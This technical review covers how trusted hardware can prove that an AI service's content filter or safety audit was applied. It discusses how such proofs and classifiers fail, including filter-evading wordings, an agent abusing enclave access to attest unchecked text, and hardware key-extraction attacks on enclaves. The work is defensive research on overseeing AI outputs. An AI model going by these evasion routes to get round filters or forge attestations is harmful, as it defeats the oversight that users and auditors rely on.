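Keeping the guardrail secret would make this search harder. Bicakci keeps the scoring rules for grant evaluation secret so that applicants can't tailor proposals to them, while auditors can still confirm that the agency used the approved rules. A guardrail's rules must be hidden from the developer, so an outside auditor would have to load them into the enclave in encrypted form. Clients then couldn't read the guardrail either and would depend on the auditor's judgement. The developer could still learn about the rules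 from the verdicts, so a secret guardrail also needs a limit on attempts.

Restricting the agent addresses a different danger, that the agent could run commands inside the enclave if a flaw in the wrapper let it. OpenClaw can run commands, and the developer adds the agent after the hardware has measured the wrapper. With access to the enclave, the agent could, for instance, request an attestation of a text that the guardrail never checked. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only plain-text instructions from the developer, and no program code. This keeps the agent from tampering with the guardrail, but the developer can still use plain-text instructions to make a model recite a prepared answer.

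More broadly, they advise users to demand proofs for guardrails that the community has tested and recommends, since few users will judge a guardrail's code themselves. That would stop a developer from attesting a useless filter. However, a wording that gets past a widely recommended guardrail works against every agent that uses it.

### Attesting an earlier test of the model

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use enclaves to prove that a model has been through a safety test, but they do not filter its answers. The three parties are the company that owns the model, an auditor with secret test questions, and the user.

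The company uploads its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor uploads its encrypted test, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the result. This statement goes into a public log. Later, an enclave that serves users loads a model only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the test result.

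The company therefore can't swap the tested model for another, and it can't train the model on questions it never sees. But the test result describes only the model's average behaviour. The audited version of Llama 3.1 produced toxic output for 2.4% of 500 ToxicChat prompts. A user who receives a toxic answer gets a valid attestation with the same good result as everyone else. Proof-of-guardrail checks the answer itself. Jin and colleagues add that developers can adopt a new guardrail without repeating a full audit.

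A company could also repeat the test to try to get a better result. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three machine configurations and found toxic output in 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of cases. They attribute the differences to random word choice. If the host can withhold statements from the log, the company can publish only the 1.7% result. The auditor could prevent this by having the enclave register each test in the log before the test begins.

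The trial used weights compressed to 4 bits each because the enclave had little memory. For companies that want to serve the full model, the protocol includes a signed statement that the compressed version came from the full one, and Schnabl and colleagues present an audit of the compressed version as a valid approximation for the full model. This is a considerable assumption, since the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the full model on a GPU scored 58.9%. An audit result for one therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

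The enclave had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same job cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU, so the enclave was 2.2 times as expensive as the processor and nearly 50 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times for the GPU, but that figure compares the GPU with the ordinary processor rather than with the enclave. The team expects an overhead of about 5 times with GPUs that support enclaves.

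Each of these systems has its own protocol. *Cove*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this a weakness of existing work because every new arrangement of companies, auditors and data needs a new chain of trust.

### Whether the filter is right

An attestation is equally valid for a good verdict and a bad one, so the filter's error rate needs separate evidence. In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe texts, and 59% of the texts it flagged were in fact unsafe. Together with the results for safe texts, these figures imply roughly the following for 1,000 texts:

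| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail allows |
|---|---|---|
| 227 unsafe texts | 123 | 104 |
| 773 safe texts | 85 | 688 |

About one in eight of the texts that passed the filter was unsafe, and all of them would have received valid proofs. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that nobody can promise a classifier that makes no mistakes. It proves that if a model can produce any text, a filter that blocks exactly the forbidden texts exists only if the forbidden set is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine in finite time whether a text belongs to the set. A blocklist is decidable because a program can search it, but a rule against texts with a certain meaning or effect may not be. Using a language model as the filter doesn't remove this limit. The theorem assumes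 that texts can be of unlimited length. Any forbidden set of texts of at most 2,000 characters is finite and therefore decidable, but this is little help in practice because nobody can write out the list.

Researchers can still try to prove something about a particular classifier. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, did so for three classifiers they had trained themselves, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each one converts a text into a list of numbers, x, and its last layer then computes the score

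σ(w · x + b)

where w and b are fixed weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier flags the text as harmful if the score exceeds a threshold.

The team drew a box around the number lists of 10,000 known harmful texts and tested whether every point in the box scores above the threshold. Because σ is increasing, they only needed to check the corner with the lowest score. That corner takes each number's lowest value in the box if the number's weight is positive, and its highest value if the weight is negative.

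For example, a classifier might represent each text by two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and use weights (2, −1), b = −1 and a threshold of 0.5. For two harmful texts at (1, 0) and (3, 4), 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 equals 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so the classifier correctly flags both. But the box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), where the sum is −3 and the score is 0.05. The check therefore reports a failure, even though neither text is at that corner.

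All three classifiers failed at both thresholds the team tried, whether it used a single box or several smaller ones. With several boxes, a classifier failed if at least one box contained a failure. The example shows why this result is weaker than it sounds. Kezins and colleagues rotated their boxes to fit the data more tightly, but with hundreds or thousands of numbers per text, most of a box is still empty. A failing point may therefore not correspond to any text, and there is no way to convert it back into one.

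More telling are the harmful texts themselves, some of which scored far below the threshold. Any box that contains such a text has to fail, whatever its shape. The team also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful texts and calculated what share of each distribution lies above the threshold:

| Classifier | Threshold | Caught of 100 harmful test texts | Share of the fitted distribution above the threshold | Lowest score of a known harmful text |
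|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 55% | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 90% | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 80% | 0.003 |

The fitted shares are exact for the curves, but the curves may not describe real texts well. The Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful texts in the test, which would almost never happen if it missed a fifth of such texts. But its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, and at least one of the 10,000 texts scored 0.003. The proofs also cover only the last layer, not the much larger part of the network that turns a text into numbers.

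An enclave could at least include the filter's measured error rate with its verdict. If the filter went through an audit like the one Schnabl and colleagues designed for models, each attestation could record that this filter allowed the response and caught 54% of the unsafe texts in a named test. Users would then know how well the filter works on texts like those in the test, but the 54% would not apply to a text that the developer selected because it passes.

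## How the trusted part itself can fail

If the trusted part fails, clients can receive wrong verdicts with valid tags and notice nothing unusual. The cause may be a bug in the verifier, a crafted answer from the operating system, an attack on the hardware or a mistake in checking the attestation.

### Bugs in a small program

Arasu and colleagues found bugs in FastVer's code while building FastVer2, its provably correct successor. One bug let the host call a verifier thread again before an earlier call had finished.

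Suppose a thread's write-set hash is 500, and two overlapping calls add 30 and 12. Both read 500. One stores 530, then the other stores 512, and the 30 is lost. With the right timing, a host might drop a false record from the read-set hash and the true record it replaced from the write-set hash. The hashes would then match, and the verifier would approve a wrong value with a genuine signature. FastVer2 prevents overlapping calls by putting a lock on each thread.

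The FastVer2 proof takes up most of about 22,000 lines of F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. It shows that the running code, including the interaction between threads, provides the guarantee of FastVer's design, which is that all certified reads and writes fit a single sequence unless two different inputs have the same hash.

The proof still relies on several assumptions:

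- The theorem says what clients actually need.
- F*, the automatic prover Z3, the translator from F* to C and the C compiler all work correctly.
- So do a few short pieces of connecting code between the main program and its separately proven parsers and cryptography.
- The enclave isolates the program from the host.
- The host can't pose as a client.

The theorem would still hold without the last assumption, but it would be useless. If a client stores 5 and later gets back 6, the host could justify that answer by inserting a write of 6 in between. Clients therefore have to authenticate their requests, which the proof leaves to other parts of the system.

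FastVer2 handled more than 10 million operations a second on a store of 16 million records. It was about five times slower than FastVer, partly because its hash function is about 50 times slower. Replacing that function with a trivial, insecure one raised throughput by about 50%, but FastVer was still three times as fast. The team measured two other causes, which account for about 5% and 7%, and considers none of the causes fundamental. The screening service needs only 2,000 operations a second, so the proven code is already 5,000 times faster than necessary.

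### Crafted answers from the operating system

A correct program can still go wrong if it relies on false information. Enclaves depend on the host's operating system for files, network connections and often the time. In an Iago attack, named after the character who deceives Othello, a malicious operating system responds to an enclave's system calls with values chosen to make the enclave misbehave.

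Suppose the verifier requests memory to hold an incoming text, and the operating system returns the address where the verifier keeps the blocklist's root. If the verifier doesn't check the address, it copies the text over the root. Whoever wrote the text has then chosen the root, and the host can substitute a list of its own and prove that any item is absent from it. The attestation remains valid because the program hasn't changed. A client would notice only if the tag included the root and the client compared that root with the publisher's.

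Every call to the operating system needs a check for such answers, so a program with fewer calls is easier to protect. Vavala, Neves and Steenkiste, in *Secure Tera-scale Data Crunching with a Small TCB*, compare systems that run existing applications in enclaves. Some expose tens of calls and others hundreds, many for reading and writing files. Putting much of an operating system inside the enclave reduces the number of calls but adds all that code to the trusted computing base.

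Their own system, LaStGT, needs no file calls. The program treats a dataset of up to a terabyte as if it were already in memory:

1. The program tries to read a block that isn't there, and the processor interrupts it.
2. Untrusted code fetches the block from the disk.
3. A trusted routine checks the block against a hash tree.
4. The program continues only if the hash is right.

FastVer2 has a similarly narrow interface of three functions, which start the verifier, submit a log of operations and return the number of batches that have passed. A small proven layer around them checks every memory address the host supplies and copies the log into the enclave before reading it. The layer never gives the host the address of the verifier's own data.

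### A circuit board under the memory

Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. All three encrypt data in the server's memory modules, but current server versions always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. Sakurai (2026) identifies this in *TEE Anchor* as a major cause of recent physical attacks. If a verifier writes each verdict to the same address, an observer can submit one listed item and one unlisted item, note the two encrypted values, and recognise every later verdict. Similar comparisons can reveal parts of a secret key.

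In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Systems affected | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 memory | up to $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic and can expose attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | under 50 euros | Redirects memory addresses, which can expose or change protected data |
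| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with the newer DDR5 memory | under $1,000 | Exposes Intel attestation keys and signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, and the figure for WireTap comes from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster: TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, whereas they used second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which a server's owner already has.

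Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date. With that key, they could sign attestations for programs that ran without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for protected GPUs by presenting one from a different computer.

An attacker therefore needs physical access to only one suitable machine, which doesn't have to be the server running the service. The screening company could buy such a machine, extract its key and use it to sign attestations for a verifier that doesn't exist. Clients would see the expected measurement and accept any verdict the company tagged. They would have no reason to suspect anything unless the manufacturer learned of the leak and revoked the key.

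Interposers also bring back the rollback problem. The older SGX processors for personal computers detected replayed memory, but Chuang and colleagues explain that the server versions lost this protection as the limit on encrypted memory rose from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM can replay encrypted memory. An attacker could use this to restore an old sequence number or blocklist root while the verifier is running. A verifier that reads its hardware counter only after a restart would not detect the change.

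### Who owns the server

Intel said of WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks. It did not plan to register them as vulnerabilities, and it advised clients to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected. It added that an integrity mode in some newer processors can help against redirected addresses. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), also called physical attacks out of scope and announced no fixes. Chuang and colleagues report that a software update can't repair the memory encryption in Intel's current processors.

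The manufacturers' position is reasonable if the attacker is an intruder on the network or an administrator who can't enter the server room. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, points out that the company that runs a cloud's software usually also keeps the machines in its own buildings. Under the security model, clients don't have to trust that company to run the software, but they do have to trust it with the hardware. This model doesn't protect clients from a screening company that wants to falsify verdicts on its own servers.

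Clients can instead ask for evidence of who keeps the machine. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. A client checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the identifier in it matches the one in the organisation's certificate. An attestation signed with a key stolen from another machine fails this second check because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor it was stolen from.

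| Evidence of who keeps the machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Sakurai's certificates | Clients have to trust the organisation's physical security |
| Intel's ownership certificates | Only for Intel's SGX and TDX |
| AMD's keys for cloud providers | Only for SEV-SNP, and intended for cloud companies |
| A separate security chip (TPM) in the server | About 300 to 550 milliseconds for each signed statement |
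| Proof of Cloud, a shared public register | Adding a machine can require a physical inspection and needs a majority vote |

In Sakurai's tests on Intel systems, checking the certificate added about 5 milliseconds. But a certificate from the screening company would confirm only that the possible attacker has the machine, so the company would have to rent its servers from a cloud provider that gains nothing from false verdicts.

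### Attacks without opening the case

Knowing who keeps a machine doesn't help if that organisation's software operators can extract its keys remotely. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, demonstrated this on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD gives each version of the processor's internal software, or firmware, its own attestation key. In simplified form, the processor starts with a root secret s_255 and hashes it repeatedly:

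s_{i−1} = H(s_i)

Firmware version 7 receives s_7. It can compute s_6, but not s_8, since nobody can run the hash function backwards. An attacker who breaks version 7 therefore can't pretend to run version 8.

Shen and Qin found a way to use old firmware to run their own code on the processor's security unit and then recover the root secret. Anyone with that secret can compute the keys for all versions, so a compromised machine can pass as fully updated. The attacker must control the host's software and be able to replace its firmware, which an operator can do without touching the server.

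AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed. But that vulnerability is in code built permanently into the chip, so firmware updates don't remove it. Clients can protect themselves by refusing attestations from Milan processors.

TDXRay (2026) is also a software attack, in which a malicious cloud operator uses side channels against virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. Side channels reveal information through effects such as a program's use of the processor's cache. The researchers notified Intel and several companies that offer private AI services, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in November 2025. A side channel that reveals a user's text breaks confidentiality but leaves the verdict correct, while one that reveals the verifier's key also lets the host forge verdicts.

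Programmers can reduce this danger by writing cryptographic code whose running time and memory accesses don't depend on the key. This doesn't stop every physical attack. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from such code by watching the memory traffic.

### Mistakes in checking the attestation

Many clients have an attestation service check the evidence and sign a short result. The service needs the manufacturer's certificates, a list of acceptable measurements (called reference values), and a policy for comparing the two with the evidence. A client that relies on the result adds the service to its trusted computing base.

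*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that every enclave platform has its own evidence format, so existing services use a separate plugin for each. These plugins have to read data that an attacker may have written, and they often depend on large C and C++ libraries with a history of serious flaws. An attacker who takes over the plugin for a rarely used platform can control the whole service and obtain false results for every other platform.

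In TrustMee, the evidence specifies which program should check it, and the service runs that program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. An attacker could specify a program that approves everything, so the service includes the program's hash in its signed result, and the client accepts the result only if it recognizes the hash. A bad program can still approve false evidence for its own platform but can't interfere with others. For Intel's platforms, TrustMee was as fast as the existing service once it was running. For AMD's, it added less than 3 milliseconds when it used the host's own libraries for cryptography.

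TrustMee assumes that enclave hardware never signs a false statement. TEE.fail violates this assumption, and no checking program can detect a false statement that has a valid signature.

The list of reference values can also be wrong. Suppose version 5 of the verifier allows overlapping calls and version 6 fixes the bug. If the list still accepts version 5, the host can run it, exploit the bug and present a valid attestation. If the list doesn't yet include version 6, clients reject every updated server. Leaving out version 6 stops the service, so somebody will notice within minutes. Leaving in version 5 produces no error, and an operator who wants to avoid interruptions has a reason to keep old versions on the list.

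A leaked key causes a similar problem, because clients accept it until they learn that it has been withdrawn. Sakurai notes that a manufacturer may take time to withdraw a key, so his design lets the organisation withdraw its own certificate for the machine. Checking for withdrawn certificates added less than a millisecond. The client still needs current lists of withdrawn certificates, which a host could withhold. As with the blocklist, an expiry date on each list limits how long an old one remains usable.

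### Other places to put the trust

Enclaves on the host's server are fast, but the alternatives avoid some of their weaknesses.

| Root of trust | Cost | What clients still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on the host's server | Microseconds per tag | Nobody extracts its keys, either physically or through software |
| Separate chip | Often tens or hundreds of milliseconds per operation | The chip is secure, and so is any software outside it that does part of the checking |
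| Client's own device | Computing time and data transfer for every client | The device is secure and knows the current list version |
| Several verifiers from different makers | Each verifier repeats the check | Too few of them fail together to approve a false verdict |
| Proofs without trusted hardware | For the language models described earlier, 41 to 94 times the normal computation and about 20 seconds to check | The cryptography and the checking program are sound, and somebody supplies the current commitment |

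A separate chip can keep its keys out of the server's main memory, where the interposers work. But at the speed of the smartcard that Levin and colleagues tested, the screening service would need about 190 cards to deliver 1,000 verdicts a second. Separate chips also have flaws. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, an attack that targets security chips' attestation keys and needs no physical access. A TPM also can't isolate a large program by itself. When Vavala and colleagues built LaStGT on a TPM, they had to trust a hypervisor, the software layer that separates the program from the operating system. In their proposed SGX version, the processor isolates the program instead.

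If the client's own device checks the evidence, the host's owner has no access to the verifier. This works well for a blocklist, and Merbaum and colleagues' laptop test showed that it can work even for a large language model with public weights. But other people can't rely on a check run on one client's device, since that client could have changed the software.

With several verifiers, the service can require a minimum number of approvals. If any two of three are enough, an attacker has to break two. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are compromised is then

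3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

In practice, failures in different verifiers are often related. The TEE.fail attack worked against both Intel and AMD enclaves, so an owner with access to the server room could attack both with much the same equipment. The verifiers therefore need different owners and locations as well as different makers.

In *Crossroads*, Austgen, Vilardell and Juels (2026) use this approach to control cryptocurrency accounts. A committee holds a signing key in separate shares, so no member has the whole key, and the committee can sign only if enough members cooperate. For a screening service, the client would check a single signature however many verifiers took part. Austgen and colleagues note that attackers have compromised such committees before, so they suggest enclaves as an extra defence, but their main security guarantee doesn't depend on enclaves.

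Proofs of computation remove the need for trusted hardware on the host, but they don't show that the data is current. The publisher's signed statements show this for the blocklist. For the strike counters, something outside the host's control has to store the latest state. If proofs cover the rest, it only needs to store a sequence number and a 32-byte hash, which fit on even a very small chip.

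## A complete design for auditing a screening service

The protocol below combines the earlier checks to protect a request to the screening service from start to finish. It is an illustration built from published parts, not a deployed system, and nobody has tested the combination or proven it secure.

In the example request, a user asks the model to summarise a web page. The request contains the page's address, in a separate field, and a text of 2,000 characters. The service looks up the address in a blocklist of 2^20 hashed addresses, the model writes an answer of about 2,000 characters, and the classifier scores the answer. A million users together send 1,000 requests a second.

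### The trusted parts

The design has two enclaves, one for the verifier with its 4 kilobytes of memory and one for the classifier. Jin and colleagues instead use a single wrapper for the guardrail and the code that controls the agent's messages, which leaves fewer connections to protect. Separate enclaves limit the damage from a bug. A classifier on a GPU needs drivers and model code many times the size of the verifier. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that code can falsify scores, but can't reach the keys that authenticate verdicts or change the result of a blocklist lookup.

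The verifier cannot store a million user keys, so it computes each key when needed, as MAC(master key, user name). For each user, the host stores a record of the number of strikes, the last request number and the last sequence number. A hash tree covers these records, and the verifier keeps only the root.

| What the verifier stores | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Master key, signing key and the key it shares with the classifier enclave | 96 |
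| Keys it shares with three peers, which back up its state | 96 |
| The publisher's statement: list name, version, number of entries, root and expiry | 64 |
| Root of the user table | 32 |
| Latest number and hash of the log's hash chain | 40 |
| Run number and state number, for restarts | 16 |
| About ten finished verdicts waiting for release | 600 |

The total is less than a kilobyte, which leaves room for the evidence.

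Before the first request, the client's software checks the verifier's attestation and the certificate of the organisation that keeps the machine. The software then receives its user key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the verifier. The verifier checks the classifier enclave's attestation against a measurement in its own code, so anyone who reads that code can tell which classifier it accepts.

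### From the request to the release

| Step | Message | Stored state the verifier uses | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client to host: user name, request number, address, text, and a tag over the first three and the text's hash | None | None yet. The client starts a timer. |
| 2 | Host to model: the request. Model to host: the answer | None | None |
| 3 | Host to classifier enclave: user name, request number and answer. Enclave to host: a tagged statement with the user name, request number, answer's hash, classifier version and score | None | None yet |
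| 4 | Host to verifier: user name, request number, address, text's hash and the client's tag | Master key | The tag fits this user's key. |
| 5 | Host to verifier: the user's record and its path | Root of the user table | The path leads to the root, the request number is higher than the last one, and the user has fewer than three strikes. |
| 6 | Host to verifier: two list entries and their paths | Publisher's statement | The paths lead to the list's root, the entries are neighbours, and the hash of the normalised address falls between them. |
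| 7 | Host to verifier: the classifier's statement | Key shared with the classifier enclave | The tag is valid, the user name and request number match, and the score is below the threshold. |
| 8 | Verifier to peers: its new state, with the updated user table and hash chain | Keys shared with the peers | At least two of the three peers confirm. |
| 9 | Verifier to client, through the host: verdict, sequence number, list version, expiry and tag. The host adds the answer. | Finished verdicts | None |
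| 10 | None | None | The client checks the tag against its own request and the exact answer it received, then the sequence number, list version and expiry. If everything fits before the timer runs out, it displays the answer. |

The verifier checks the answer only after the model has produced it. An earlier check would prevent nothing, because the host runs the model and can give it any request. The verifier controls whether the answer is released. If the model can also call tools, each call needs its own approval, which the tool checks before it runs.

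The verifier can work from hashes of the request and the answer, without receiving the text of either. The client's tag covers the hash of the request text, and the classifier enclave hashes the same copy of the answer that it scores.

The request number serves as the nonce, and the verifier issues only one verdict per request number. If the host withholds a "block" verdict until the client times out, the client can detect this from the gap in sequence numbers when its next verdict arrives.

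The host must also present evidence for a refusal, either the matching list entry with its path or a score at or above the threshold. The verifier then tags a "block". Only a listed address adds a strike, because the user's own software authenticated that address. If harmful answers also added strikes, the host could get an innocent user suspended by answering their requests with harmful texts.

The host can still try answers until one passes. Recording the hash of a single answer before the classifier scores it would prevent this in the enclave, but the company could still do it on its own copy of the classifier, so the protocol omits that step.

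### Where to run the classifier

The company could run the classifier on the host and have the second enclave rerun it on a random sample of the texts, instead of running every text through the enclave.

| | Classifier in an enclave | Classifier on the host, with 300 verdicts in a million repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for 1,000 requests a second | About three GPUs with enclave protection (estimate) | About three ordinary GPUs (estimate) and six processor cores in an enclave |
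| The host uses a cheaper model that changes 1% of verdicts | The enclave prevents it. | The sample exposes it with 95% probability. |
| The host falsifies one score | The enclave prevents it. | The sample exposes it with 0.03% probability. |
| When the check is complete | Before release | Up to 33 minutes after release |

The 33 minutes consist of 17 to collect a million verdicts and almost 17 for six cores to repeat 300 of them.

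The illustration uses the enclave because the service has to prevent even a single falsified score. With sampling, step 7 would accept the host's own score, and the tag would have to mark the verdict as provisional.

The blocklist does not involve this trade-off, because the verifier can check a proof for each lookup in about 10 microseconds.

### Restarts

Every request changes the user table, so the verifier's state changes 1,000 times a second. If the host could restart the verifier with an older state, it could erase suspended users' strikes.

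The usual defence is the hardware counter described earlier. *CRISP* (2024) favours the counters in a type of flash storage, which are faster and last much longer than those in TPM chips. But neither it nor *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), which describes the same defence, shows a counter handling 1,000 changes a second.

A counter also can't restore the service's latest state after it detects a rollback. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rollbaccine* that detection turns a rollback into a denial of service. Their system therefore copies disk writes to another machine and restores the lost data from there.

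The illustration does the same with the verifier's state. The part that changes is only about 150 bytes, so three peers, small trusted programs in separate buildings, can each store all of it. The verifier collects verdicts for 10 milliseconds, sends the peers its new state, and releases the tags once two peers have confirmed. After a restart, it waits for replies from two peers and continues from the newer state. This works because any two of the three peers include at least one that confirmed the latest release.

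The host might also start a second copy of the verifier while the first is still running. Each start therefore requires a new run number from at least two peers. A peer grants each number only once and then ignores all earlier runs, so the first copy can no longer collect two confirmations.

In most of Chu and colleagues' tests, copying the writes added at most 19% overhead. But a simulated mail server, which often has to wait until its data is safely stored, had a throughput overhead of 71% and 2.7 times the delay. The verifier resembles the mail server because it must save its state before releasing a verdict. Grouping verdicts reduces the saves from 1,000 to 100 a second.

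### What one request costs

The table assumes a 100-byte address. The times for the two hash trees come from Arasu and colleagues' benchmark, in which one thread handled about 100,000 hash-tree operations a second. The other times are estimates.

| Part of the protocol | Data | Hashes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's tag and final check | 105 extra bytes over the network | 3 | under 0.1 ms (estimate) |
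| Classifier enclave | 2,092 bytes | 1 | 10 ms (estimate) |
| Verifier: request, classifier's statement and new tag | 256 bytes | 3 | 0.015 ms (estimate) |
| Verifier: checking and updating the user's record | 672 bytes | 42 | 0.01 ms (from measured rate) |
| Verifier: proof that the address is not listed | 704 bytes | 23 | 0.01 ms (from measured rate) |
| Backup with the three peers | 55 bytes | 0 | 7 ms (estimate) |
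| Total | | 72 | about 17 ms |

The verifier reads about 1.6 kilobytes per request and computes 68 hashes and four authentication codes. In the worst case, when the two list entries are on either side of the middle of the tree, it reads 2.2 kilobytes and computes 86 hashes. At 1,000 requests a second, it uses about 3.5% of one processor core.

The classifier's time is the least certain part of the estimate. A GPU that performs 200 trillion multiplications a second would process 500 tokens in 2.5 milliseconds, and the estimate includes another 7.5 milliseconds for waiting and data transfer. Jin and colleagues measured 547 milliseconds for a guardrail eight times as large, which their wrapper called over the internet. With a classifier that slow, the total would be about 0.55 seconds.

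The log grows by roughly 100 bytes per verdict, or 8.6 gigabytes a day. The host stores it. Every 10,000 verdicts, the verifier signs the latest hash of the chain for outside auditors.

### When a check fails or takes too long

The client fails closed, meaning it displays no answer without a valid approval. It should distinguish a tagged "block" from a missing verdict and tell the user which occurred. Otherwise the host could suppress an answer and blame the filter.

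The software also shouldn't resend a request automatically. If it did, the host could withhold the "block" verdicts for one listed address until the user had three strikes for a single mistake.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the opposite choice for models on its Azure cloud. If the filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering". The reply includes an error message about the filtering failure, but its status code is 200, the same as for an answer that passed the filter. A program that checks only the status code can't detect the failure, so Microsoft advises developers to check for the error message. They can then discard the unfiltered answer.

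This is a reasonable default if the company running the service is honest and an interruption would do more harm than an occasional unfiltered text. A dishonest host could slow the filter down on purpose and delete the error message. In the illustration, the host gains nothing by deleting messages, because the client needs a valid tag.

Failing closed makes the service less reliable. Suppose the verifier and the classifier enclave each work 99.9% of the time and each peer works 99% of the time, with independent failures. The service would be unavailable for about 20 hours a year. If it failed open instead, it would release about 72 million unfiltered answers in that time.

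The client can insist on a tag because it knows which verifier has to approve. *Who Resolves Your DNS?* (2026) deals with a harder case, in which a domain name query can pass through several servers. Each participating server signs an entry that covers the client's nonce, the question and the response, and links it to the previous entry with a hash. A server can decline to add an entry, and the client can't detect the omission and refuse the answer, because it doesn't know how many entries to expect.

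### Attacks and remaining gaps

| Attack | Check that catches it | When | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged verdict | The client checks the tag. | Before display | Anyone who extracts the verifier's keys can forge verdicts. |
| Old verdict | The client compares the request number. | Before display | A client that restores an old backup might reuse a number. |
| Old list | The verifier accepts only newer versions, and the client checks version and expiry. | Before display if the client knows the latest version, otherwise at expiry | The host can withhold an update until the old list expires. |
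| Swapped output | The client hashes the answer it received. | Before display | The host can submit an answer that belongs to another question. If the classifier finds it harmless, it passes. |
| Skipped filter | The client finds no valid tag. | At once, or when the timer runs out | A user can install software that ignores tags. If the host also runs the model, no independent count reveals this. |
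| Omitted record | The client checks sequence numbers, and the auditor recomputes the hash chain. | At the client's next verdict, or at the next signature about ten seconds later | The host can refuse to hand over the log. |
| Restarted verifier | The peers supply the latest state. | Before the first new verdict | Two peers might fail together or help the host. |
| Disguised item | The verifier normalises the address, and the classifier may recognise harmful content in the answer. | Before display, or never | A new address can redirect to a listed page, and a user can write an address into the text instead of its field. |
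| Classifier error | None | Only after a complaint or a separate test | The harmful answer has a valid tag. |

The protocol can miss swapped outputs because it doesn't prove which model wrote the answer. A classifier that scores the question and answer together might detect some mismatches. Ruling them all out would require proving the model's computation or running the model in an enclave.

A correct lookup can also miss a harmful page that the publisher never listed. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) found that popular free blocklists for domain name filters differ in content and performance, although their publishers offer them as alternatives to one another. The client's choice of list can therefore change the verdict even if every proof is valid.

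### Comparison with SecureDNA

SecureDNA, which the SecureDNA Foundation launched in late 2022, is a working system with a similar task. Laboratories that make synthetic DNA use it to check orders against a database of hazardous sequences. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examines version 1.0.8, partly by reconstructing its protocols from about 64,000 lines of source code.

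The laboratory acts as the client. It disguises the ordered sequence and sends it to several key servers, each of which applies its share of a secret key. The laboratory combines the replies into a keyed hash and queries the database for that hash. The method resembles the blinded lookups described earlier and keeps the order secret from both the key servers and the database.

| | Illustration | SecureDNA |
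|---|---|---|
| Who learns the query | The host | The customer and the laboratory |
| Who can read the list | The host | The curator who fills the database. The others work with keyed hashes. |
| Evidence for "not listed" | Neighbouring entries with their paths | The database's answer, with an optional signature since version 1.1.0 |
| What ties an answer to its request | Request number and hashes in the tag | Nothing in version 1.0.8 beyond the encrypted connection |
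| Disguised items | Normalisation and the classifier | Selected mutants in the database, which the operators change periodically |

Because answers aren't tied to requests, an attacker could potentially swap two answers, which the illustration's tag prevents. If a laboratory reconnected to the database with the same encryption keys, TLS would number messages from zero again, so the third response in each connection would have the same number. An attacker on the network could then swap those two responses without invalidating TLS's authentication code, and a hazardous order could receive the answer for a harmless one. SecureDNA's software doesn't allow such reconnections, so the attack doesn't currently work, but Sherman and colleagues recommend tying each response to its query because a later version might allow them.

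Version 1.1.0 adds an optional mode called verifiable screening. The laboratory sends a hash of its query, and the database returns a signature that covers this hash, the response and other data. The laboratory can keep the signature as proof that it screened the order. Sherman and colleagues did not study this mode but expect it could also prevent swaps if the developers implement it properly.

A signature shows who gave the answer, but a compromised database can sign a false "not listed". The proof in the illustration would expose the false answer. SecureDNA could in principle provide such a proof by building a hash tree over its keyed hashes and having the database show the two neighbours of the queried hash. However, every lookup would then reveal two of the list's hashes, which an attacker could collect and compare with hashes obtained from the key servers. Limits on the number of queries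 would therefore be even more important for keeping the list secret.

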